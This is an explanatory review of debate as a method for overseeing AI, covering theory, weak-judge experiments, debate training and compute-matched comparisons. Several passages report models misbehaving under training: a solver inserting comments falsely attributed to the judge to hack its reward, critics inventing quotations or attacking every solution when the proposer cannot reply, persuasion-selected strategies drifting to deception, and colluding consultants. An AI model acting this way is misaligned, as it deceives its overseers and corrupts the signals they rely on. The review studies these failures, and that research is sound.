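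The result still requires a suitable argument, a rule for combining its parts that everyone accepts, and a human who judges the final small claim correctly. A long chain of reasoning, such as a proof with 50 necessary steps, is as fragile as the list of 50 papers because one false step invalidates it. An honest debater whose only argument is such a proof will lose if the limit on fragility is strict, but with a loose limit the protocol saves little work compared with checking every step.

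This is consistent with the babbling result. Chen and colleagues prove that the desire to win guarantees nothing by itself. Li and colleagues add rules that make it possible to trace a false claim to a specific false part, and a judge who can recognise that part as false. The guarantee comes from those additions, which most experiments with competitive chatbots lack because the debaters argue freely and the judge reads the whole exchange.

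### When agreement helps a weak judge

Jiang and colleagues justify Disagreement Resolution by pointing to a different weakness of judges. In their theory, one consultant starts out right and the other wrong. In competitive debate the two continue to disagree, and the judge has to choose between them. Jiang and colleagues assume that this choice approaches a coin flip as the judge's ability falls to zero, whatever the transcript contains. They therefore assume that a good argument can't help the weakest judges, although Irving and colleagues hoped debate would provide that help.

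In Disagreement Resolution the consultants may agree first, and the theory assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an agreement. Ignoring the rare exceptions, the judge's accuracy is

P(both right) + *q* × P(still divided)

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. If *q* is the same in a competitive debate, a little algebra shows that Disagreement Resolution does better exactly when the share of agreements that are right is greater than *q*. A judge who picks the right side in 60% of debates should therefore prefer it only if more than 60% of the consultants' agreements are correct.

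In Theorem 3 of the study, Jiang and colleagues use *calibration*, the match between a consultant's confidence and its results, to explain why the agreements should be correct. Let *p* be the probability that a consultant gives to the correct answer, and let *Z* be 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The calibration score β is the average of (*Z* − *p*)², so lower is better. They claim that a consultant is wrong with probability at most 4β. Both consultants are then right with probability at least 1 − 8β, which, if β is small enough, is higher than a weak judge's 50% chance of being right in a competitive debate.

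The claim fails for a consultant that is certain of the wrong answer. It gives the correct answer a probability of zero and doesn't choose it, so *p* and *Z* are both 0. β is then also 0, a perfect score, even though the consultant is always wrong. The proof limits how often a consultant acts against its belief, but not how often that belief is mistaken.

The bound becomes valid if *p* stands for a consultant's confidence in whichever answer it currently holds, provided that this confidence never falls below one half. Jiang and colleagues seem to have measured something of this kind, since confident wrong answers scored badly. But 1 − 8β exceeds one half only if β is below 1/16, and no consultant in the experiments could have met that condition. "High" confidence counted as 0.75, so even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would have scored (1 − 0.75)², which is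 exactly 1/16. The measured scores ran from about 0.07 for moves to or within the right answer to about 0.55 for moves to the wrong one.

The theorem therefore gives no assurance about the models tested, though the protocol may still work well for them. It also requires honest consultants, because the judge would accept a wrong answer that they had deliberately agreed on. Jiang and colleagues also prove that once consultants nearly always agree, the result depends very little on the judge's ability. They present this as an advantage for weak judges, and it is one if the consultants are trustworthy. But if the consultants collude, a better judge would add almost no protection.

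### When discussion changes nothing on average

The theories described so far are about debates with a judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, analyse debate without one, where several copies of a model read one another's answers and then vote. They represent each copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that a copy gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After every round, each copy adds one unit of weight to an answer for every copy, itself included, that gave that answer.

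Three identical copies, each with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, each have a 60% chance of being right, so on average 1.8 of the three answers will be right. After one round, each copy's weight on the right answer therefore grows on average to 4.8 out of a total of 8, which is again 60%. In a particular debate, the probability rises to 75% if all three answer correctly and falls to 37.5% if all three are wrong, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value is always its current value a *martingale*.

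Choi and colleagues compare debate among copies of a model to the Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The mix of colours drifts and gradually settles, but on average the draws don't shift it towards either colour. Similarly, the copies become more confident, but the discussion doesn't systematically move them towards the truth.

Voting does improve accuracy. If three independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with five answers it is right 68.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of copies grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is well below one half. Discussion before the vote can slightly reduce accuracy. In the example above, a vote taken after one round of discussion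 would be right 64.2% of the time instead of 64.8%, because the copies have influenced one another and now tend to make the same mistakes.

The exact result requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read each other. It may not hold for copies arranged in a line or a ring, because they read only their neighbours, or for groups of different models. For different models, Choi and colleagues show that the group's combined belief still stays level on average if all the models read each other and start with the same total weight. Mixing models therefore doesn't create an upward trend by itself.

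### What new evidence would change

The updating rule is the assumption that matters most for truth-seeking debate. The copies in this model count answers and ignore reasons, so "No, because last entry was at 14:00" has the same effect as "no". If a message contains a fact that the others missed and can check, it should move them by more than one vote. If it does, the updating rule no longer holds and the average can change.

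But exchanging reasons raises the average belief in the right answer only if reasons for right answers are, on the whole, more persuasive than reasons for wrong ones. In the example with three copies, if each right answer counts double because good reasons accompany it, the average rises from 60% to about 66% in one round. If each wrong answer counts double instead, because the wrong side argues more fluently, the average drops to about 53%.

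In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) model each response as evidence about the right way to understand the question, and they prove that debate in this model beats a vote among the first answers. They assume that at least one first response fits the correct understanding better than any other. They also assume that the responses are independent once that understanding is fixed, but concede that this may fail if models copy one another or share strong biases. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes their result and the martingale result as complementary.

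One good response may also not be enough. Hu and colleagues' own formula multiplies the clues from each response together. If two wrong responses each favour a mistaken understanding by three to one, and one right response favours the correct understanding by three to one, the three together favour the mistake by three to one. The mistake can then prevail unless the question itself favours the correct understanding strongly enough.

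Other work describes conditions under which debate can move models towards the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the average belief in the right answer rises if models give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are right more often than the rest. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) assumes that each model also updates its beliefs using its own private critique of the arguments, and proves a similar rise when that critique tends to favour the truth. Training is meant to produce this tendency. Both results depend on how well the models judge what they read. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) notes that a model can move towards a wrong answer even when the messages it reads contain useful information.

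Choi and colleagues tried to measure how much a push towards the truth could improve accuracy. In one test, any copy that reached the correct answer had to keep it for the rest of the debate. With five copies and five rounds, the group's accuracy averaged 83% over seven benchmarks, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. It also keeps lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice questions, so the gap is probably larger than better arguments could achieve.

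## Experiments with weaker judges and with trained debaters

Experimenters can put a judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text that the debaters have read, or by showing everyone the same material and choosing a judge who is worse at the task. Debate has worked much better in the first kind of experiment, but the second is closer to the problem of overseeing an AI system that is simply more capable than its overseer.

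### Hidden texts and open books

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual hidden-text test, which uses short stories. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it, and the quotes are verified. The judge hasn't read the story and must choose between two answers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and so does always trusting a consultant, who is wrong half the time.

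Two studies from 2024 shaped later work. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used texts hidden from the judges and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, both human and model. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results as showing that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

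Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story. So some of the benefit in hidden-text experiments probably comes from giving the judge evidence, not from helping the judge check an argument. Most of these experiments used free-form debate, where the debaters argue however they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies that format.

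### Letting the debaters settle the dispute

Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution on expert-level multiple-choice questions that the judge could read, drawn from three sets: GPQA (graduate science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions on more than 100 subjects). The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three sets and both judges. The last row gives the accuracy of the better consultant's first answers.

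| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Competitive debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants, no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The 13-point lead over debate is the study's main result. Debate always ran for five rounds, while the second pair often agreed within two turns, so extra rounds don't explain the lead.

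Jiang and colleagues kept only the 620 cases in which the two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50% on average, so debate's 49.2% means that five rounds of argument did not help the judges pick a side. The rise from 19.6% is not evidence of help either, because a judge working alone has to choose among all the options, while a judge of a debate chooses between two answers, one of which is right.

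The last row is a harder baseline to beat. Someone who knew from past results that Claude Sonnet 4 was usually better than GPT-4o could have accepted Claude's first answer every time and scored 64.4%, eight points more than the judges scored after Disagreement Resolution. With the second pair, Disagreement Resolution beat this baseline by less than three points.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they dropped questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time. Always trusting the same consultant would then score about 50%. Across the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and question set, Disagreement Resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. This is better evidence that exchanging reasons does some good, but after a debate the weak judges did worse on average than if they had picked a consultant at random.

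The drawback is that many of the agreements were wrong. The judges accepted almost every agreement, so their scores give a rough estimate of how often this happened, which was about 40% of the time for GPT-4o and Claude and about 30% for GLM and Kimi. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude began with the right answer on 64% of the selected questions, but after it discussed them with GPT-4o, the judges were right on only 38%. Judges who read the two consultants' arguments without any discussion between them scored 57%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o changed its mind so readily that the result depended on Claude, and Claude's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right on the hardest questions.

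They also varied the judge, adding GPT-4 as a third, generally stronger judge with the first pair. Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each question set, but trailed by about three points with the two better judges. A judge that can follow an argument seems to benefit from hearing both sides to the end. Because Jiang and colleagues assume honest consultants, the experiment tests only honest mistakes.

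### A critic for code, maths and logic

Elasky and colleagues compared their proposer-critic debate with *open consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its own solution with no critic. Open consultancy is a harder baseline to beat than ordinary consultancy, because the consultant never has to defend an answer other than its own.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The team later added about 740 competition maths problems. The judge always came from the same model family as the debaters but was sometimes much weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the grid puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. This table shows how many points of balanced accuracy the judge gained when debate replaced consultancy.

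| Task | Debaters and judge | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | +14.0 | 6.3 to 22.1 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | +13.1 | 4.8 to 21.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | +14.3 | 10.8 to 17.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | +1.1 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −3.9 to 2.4 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | +6.3 | 3.2 to 9.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | +5.8 | 2.6 to 9.2 |
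| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | −0.8 to 5.2 |

Debate clearly helped in five of the eight cases. On code and logic, where it worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. If the verdicts are to serve as rewards in training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while failing to reward a right one only slows learning.

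Elasky and colleagues attribute the failures on code to a critic that was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that summarised the critic's objections without checking them. In these pairings, judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. The two problems always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of using weaker models. Even in the successful pairings, judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Some of the gain may come from a weaker model deferring to a better-informed one, and that part would disappear with a dishonest critic.

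The paper reports *macro-F1*, the average of one F1 score for the "right" verdicts and another for the "wrong" verdicts. An F1 score combines precision and recall with equal weight. Another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 favours whichever method produces a more even mix of verdicts. Suppose half of all solutions are right and a judge guesses at random. If it accepts half of them, its macro-F1 is 50%. If it accepts nine in ten, its macro-F1 drops to about 40%, although its guesses are no less accurate. Consultancy does push judges towards acceptance, so debate could have scored higher for this reason alone.

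The team conceded the point and checked how much it mattered. For the large Qwen pair on code, judges accepted 79% of solutions after a debate and 86% after consultancy. Random guessing at those two rates would produce a difference in macro-F1 of about one point, while the actual difference was 14. Balanced accuracy, which avoids the problem, shows the same pattern of successes and failures.

Comparing debate only with consultancy can also overstate debate's benefit, a weakness that has had less attention. On maths, consultancy often did worse than showing the judge the bare solution, because the proposer's extra speeches persuaded the judge to accept mistakes. With the gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 was 75% after a debate, 68% after consultancy and 75% with no speeches, so debate's entire gain over consultancy came from the harm consultancy did. For the large Qwen pair on maths, debate's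 lead shrinks to five points when the baseline is the bare solution. The lead remains between 15 and 19 points on logic, and on code for the same Qwen pair, so those results are more reliable evidence that debate helps.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct the opinions that human overseers usually have before it starts. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a wrong general belief about the topic. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Each participant picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides, and picked again.

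Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, and barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and those who read a debate happened to start ten points lower, which left them more room to improve. Their final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who felt sure of their verdict were more reliable. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

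Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this change, like those for GPT-4o and two Gemini models, was too small to distinguish from chance. The study's title overstates the contrast with human judges. Most of the model judges were already accurate before the debates and had little to correct, and even Claude was more accurate after its debates than the human judges were after theirs.

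Carro and colleagues created mistaken judges by telling the models to adopt a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude from 13.1% to 8.1%. It is hard to say what these figures measure, because the prompt asked the model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason to. A model that keeps its false belief may only be following the first instruction.

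The study also had some judges discuss the question in groups after the debates. Human judges gained nothing from this. When three copies of Claude had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they were free to disagree, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The prompts for the mixed panels also gave the judges varied personas, so the mix of models may not account for all of the improvement.

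### Training models to win

The experiments above used models that had not been trained to debate. The kind of training Irving and colleagues had in mind might make dishonesty a losing strategy, but it might also teach models to manipulate the judge.

Early attempts at such training failed to make judges much more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed the first gain, on the hidden-story task. Its debaters argued for assigned answers, half of which were wrong.

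In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) moved to a harder setting where the model has to produce its own solution. In RLAIF (*reinforcement learning from AI feedback*), a model answers a question, a second model grades the answer, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. *Reward hacking* occurs when the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its grades keep rising while its work gets worse.

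The team, most of it at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution and the judge grades it. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, adds a short critique before the judge decides. The same model plays Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The team had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

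Without a critic, the model playing Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. It did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts matched the truth less and less often. Accuracy rose at first and then fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was slightly higher, at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the 4.7 points lost to the weak judge. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't know when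 to stop training.

The baseline and the debate differed in their training settings as well as in the critic. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch went to improving Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weak spots, which could explain part of the stability. The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and covers only maths problems with a single correct answer. On questions of judgment, a persuasive bad argument may be much harder for a judge to spot.

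Another experiment weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline went wrong sooner than it had with the normal judge. Debate with one critique held up better, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal held up best, nearly matching the normal judge's accuracy after a single critique. Even so, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and she answered in capital letters. An automatic quote check like the one in ColMAD would at least flag the invented quotations.

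### When the critic fools the judge

These results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In trial runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks, and the judge, which was biased towards length, sided with him on almost every question. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default. Their word limit prevents this, but it also leaves the critic little space to explain a subtle error.

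In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic on maths problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracies of a model trained with consultancy and one trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

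The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, regardless of quality. Sometimes it even said at first that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which let the critic speak last and reward it when the judge rejects a solution, but never for admitting that one is right. They report a single run for each condition and call the results preliminary. The proposer still kept improving under a judge that rejected so many good solutions, which is odd and somewhat encouraging. Apparently, a proposer can learn which solutions lose less badly even when it loses most of its debates.

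The mixed-sum reward that Elasky and colleagues propose would remove the first of these two faults, because it would penalize a critic for attacking a correct solution. Making the game less competitive may not be enough, though. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early experiments, the results were no better than training without a critic.

Rewards taken from theory can also fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long-text tasks with checkable answers. They describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives, even though their rewards closely matched the theory's assumptions.

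It is possible that the critic doesn't need training at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training without changing any model. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a judge score every combination. They could then calculate what would happen if a player submitted the best of *n* random attempts. If the judge's scores rank *N* solutions from worst to best, the chance that this player submits the one in position *r* is

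(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, a player submits the judge's favourite 2% of the time if it has one attempt and 18% of the time if it has ten. A larger number of attempts, *n*, therefore stands for more training, and the researchers could raise it separately for the proposer and the critic.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but with an unoptimised critic added, it raised accuracy. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task. In a control, the proposer could think for as long as the longest exchange of critique and rebuttal. This did at least as well as debate on formal proofs, but worse on programming and grid puzzles.

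This is hard to reconcile with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic. Their model trained for many steps and had time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Choosing the best of ten attempts applies much weaker optimization pressure, and Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small effect. A fixed critic may be good enough at first and become less useful as the proposer adapts to it.

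### Rewarding the truth

The experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that truth-seeking instructions like those in ColMAD would lose their effect under training that rewards winning. In most of their runs, the prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm a correct solution. Early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, and he picked at Alice's wording just as he did when prompted to attack. Training also overrode prompts that told Alice to give wrong answers. She soon learned to solve the problem instead, since correct solutions were easier to defend.

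The obvious remedy is to reward the critic for truth as well. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of Alice's solutions and the answer key. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he made only slow progress when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have responded too little to his arguments, or its votes may have been too erratic to learn from. Either would be a problem for truth-seeking debate in general, which assumes that a judge given better evidence will reach better verdicts.

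Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared selecting debate strategies for persuasion with selecting them for truth, and persuasion did better. They changed only the prompts, not the model. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of one Qwen2.5 model used these strategies in debates about a story that the judge, another copy, had not read. After each tournament, the worst half of the strategies dropped out and a model wrote variations on the rest, for 20 generations. Under the persuasion goal, each strategy was scored on whether it won, while under the truth goal, pairs of strategies were scored on how often the judge reached the right answer.

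Reedi and colleagues mainly report the *generalisation gap*, which is accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones. The gap was smaller for persuasion than for truth in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the most extreme case, with a small model and three training questions, the gap was −2.3 points for persuasion and 11.7 for truth. They also say that persuasion often matched or beat truth in accuracy on new questions, which matters more to anyone who wants correct answers.

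This result warrants caution because the truth goal selects strategies by their accuracy on the training questions, and with only three questions, some will score well by luck. Their accuracy then drops on new questions, which creates a gap. The persuasion goal never uses the correct answers, so it can't pick lucky strategies in this way. With 100 questions, the truth-selected prompts had gaps of less than 3 points at every model size.

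The truth condition also differed a lot from ColMAD. The experiment's standard prompt only told the debaters to defend opposite answers, and they drew on the same families of strategy, so one debater in a "truth-seeking" pair might have started from the instruction "You lie". The experiment shows that selecting debating prompts for correct verdicts has little advantage over selecting them for wins, but not that competitive debate is better than truth-seeking debate. In one persuasion run that the paper describes in detail, rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

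None of the training experiments described here rewards a debater for the information that its message adds, which is what Chen and colleagues proposed. *MADA-RL* (2026) comes nearest. It trains a critic that reads several models' answers before giving its own, and rewards it for being right where they were wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the main part of the training signal is

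2 × (critic's score − average score of the other models)

A critic that gives the right answer when only a quarter of the others did earns 1.5. If all the others were right, it earns nothing for agreeing and loses 2 for a wrong answer. The formula needs an answer key, and it scores only the critic's answer, so a critic could earn the full reward with an explanation that gives the judge no useful information.

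## Comparisons at equal token budgets

A debate uses several times as much computation as a single answer. If a debate of seven messages beats one answer, the arguments may have helped, or the models may simply have benefited from seven attempts. Giving both methods the same budget can rule out the second explanation, but researchers disagree about what to count toward the budget.

### What a debate costs

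In this example, the question and its instructions total 500 tokens, and each message is 300 tokens long. Two debaters answer separately, argue for two rounds and pass the transcript to a judge. The table shows how many prompt tokens come from rereading the transcript.

| Stage | Calls | Prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 2 × 500 = 1,000 | 600 |
| Round one | 2 | 2 × 1,100 = 2,200 | 600 |
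| Round two | 2 | 2 × 1,700 = 3,400 | 600 |
| Judge | 1 | 2,300 | 300 |
| Total | 7 | 8,900 | 2,100 |

An independent answer to the same question costs 500 prompt tokens and 300 generated ones. The debate's budget therefore pays for a vote among:

- 7 answers, if the two methods make the same number of calls or generate the same number of tokens
- 10 answers, if they cost the same money and a generated token costs four times as much as a prompt token
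- 13 answers, if they use the same number of tokens in total

The gap widens with more rounds. A four-round version of this debate takes 11 calls but uses as many tokens as 29 independent answers. Providers can lower the cost of rereading by storing the part of a prompt that a model has already processed, so the fairest number of independent answers to compare with a debate is often between these two counts.

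Some experimenters cap each method's output instead of measuring how many tokens it uses. A model allowed 2,100 tokens can still stop after 300, so methods with the same cap may use different numbers of tokens.

### ColMAD against repeated sampling

Chen and colleagues compared ColMAD with voting at about 14,700 tokens per item, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on their error-detection benchmark. The same budget was enough for 14 answers from one model, or about 1,050 tokens per answer, so the count almost certainly includes prompts. ColMAD scored higher than self-consistency with either model. It also beat a vote that sampled both models repeatedly, whose average F2 levelled off at about 82 by 28 calls.

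Twenty-eight answers at that rate would use about 29,000 tokens, twice ColMAD's budget. Voting had stopped improving, so the result for this pair hardly depends on whether we count calls or tokens. Voting over more samples removes random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that a model makes nearly every time.

The size of the lead is less certain. ColMAD scored about 86 with this pair in the study's main experiment, where the models ran at a temperature of zero, but averaged between 83 and 83.5 over ten runs with more random sampling. Its lead over the best vote is therefore between one and four points, and flagging too much can also raise the score.

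Chen and colleagues also measured how many tokens each kind of debate used with these two models. ColMAD used about 13,300 and competitive debate about 11,400, a difference they put at roughly 15%. That difference is probably too small to explain why competitive debate scored lower than ColMAD. Consensus-seeking debate used far fewer tokens, between 6,600 and 9,500 depending on the task, so ColMAD used 40% more on one task and twice as many on another.

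The difference in token use matters because the two designs had similar scores. Over the ten runs, ColMAD led consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 or 1.4 points with this pair, depending on which model acted as judge. Chen and colleagues didn't give consensus-seeking debate the spare tokens, which could have gone to extra participants or a larger vote. The token figures also need some caution because the consensus-seeking scores printed beside them are as much as 18 points below the ones that the study reports elsewhere, and may come from a different run or version.

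These figures may overstate ColMAD's token use. It varied by only about 1,000 tokens between items, which is hard to explain unless the average leaves out items that the agreement gate settled without a debate. If a third of items go to debate and the rest need only two short answers, ColMAD's average over all items is nearer 6,000 tokens than 13,300. A vote could also save tokens by stopping once the first few answers agree.

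### All three designs with the same number of calls

Chen and colleagues also tested all three designs on other tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the debaters. Here they matched the number of calls. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and AIME 2024 is a difficult school mathematics competition. The third test measures the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. Each cell gives results from the smallest budget to the largest.

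| | GSM8K: 4, 8, 16 calls | AIME 2024: 4, 8, 16 calls | Harmful requests: 2, 4, 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 90.4, 91.4, 90.8 | 13.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 14.6, 18.9, 31.7 |
| Llama alone | 88.8, 89.6, 89.4 | 3.3, 6.7, 6.7 | 14.3, 9.9, 15.3 |
| ColMAD | 90.0, 90.2, 90.6 | 10.0, 10.0, 20.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3 |
| Consensus-seeking | 88.0, 87.8, 87.8 | 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 20.3, 20.5, 23.2 |
| Competitive | 88.4, 47.4, 56.4 | 16.7, 3.3, 3.3 | 7.3, 23.5, 30.3 |

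On GSM8K, Qwen alone was slightly better than ColMAD at every budget, even though a debater's call usually uses more tokens than a fresh answer. ColMAD beat the other two kinds of debate. Competitive debate's score fell 41 points when its budget rose from four calls to eight. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time will usually agree, so the competitive format may have caused the drop by making one of them defend a wrong answer.

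The differences on AIME are too small to rank the methods, because the competition has only 30 problems. ColMAD solved six (20%) and Qwen four (13.3%). At the smallest budget, competitive debate solved five, Qwen four and ColMAD three.

ColMAD's advantage is much larger on harmful requests. Almost none succeeded against it, while every other method let through at least 7%. However, a system that refused every request would let none through, and the comparison includes no harmless requests to show whether ColMAD refuses too much. The comparison also measures caution more than the ability to settle a factual dispute.

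### A ceiling that most methods left unused

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, capped three methods at 960 generated tokens per question. The first was a single answer. The second was a majority vote among three answers of up to 320 tokens each. The third was a seven-call debate in which two agents each wrote an answer (up to 192 tokens), a rebuttal (128) and a closing statement (64), and a moderator gave the verdict (192).

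The test questions were 300 from MuSiQue, which require a model to combine facts from several passages, and 150 from GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

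Debate came first only with Llama on MuSiQue, where it beat voting by ten questions out of 300. The median single answer there was 9 tokens long and the three votes together came to 26, while a debate generated 518. A nine-token answer is too short to include written reasoning, so debate may have helped mainly by making Llama write its reasoning down.

Prompts made up most of the cost. Each call included about 2,000 tokens of passages, so a single answer used about 2,000 tokens of passages, a vote among three answers about 6,000, and a debate about 14,000. At Amazon's prices, a debate cost 2.4 times as much as the three-answer vote, or about as much as a vote among seven answers. The study doesn't include a seven-answer vote, which would have been the natural comparison.

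On GSM8K, voting unexpectedly reduced Ministral's accuracy by 16 points compared with a single answer. Hu and colleagues traced part of this drop to sampling settings that made the model's arithmetic unreliable. Debate's lead over voting here is therefore weak evidence for debate, especially since a single answer was more accurate than both.

### Safe cases and useful cases

Debate uses many tokens, so it would be useful to know in advance which questions need it. Hu and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the three votes could identify those questions. The table shows the results for Llama on MuSiQue. "Corrected" means that the vote was wrong and the debate was right, and "spoiled" means the reverse.

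| The three votes | Questions | Vote was right | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

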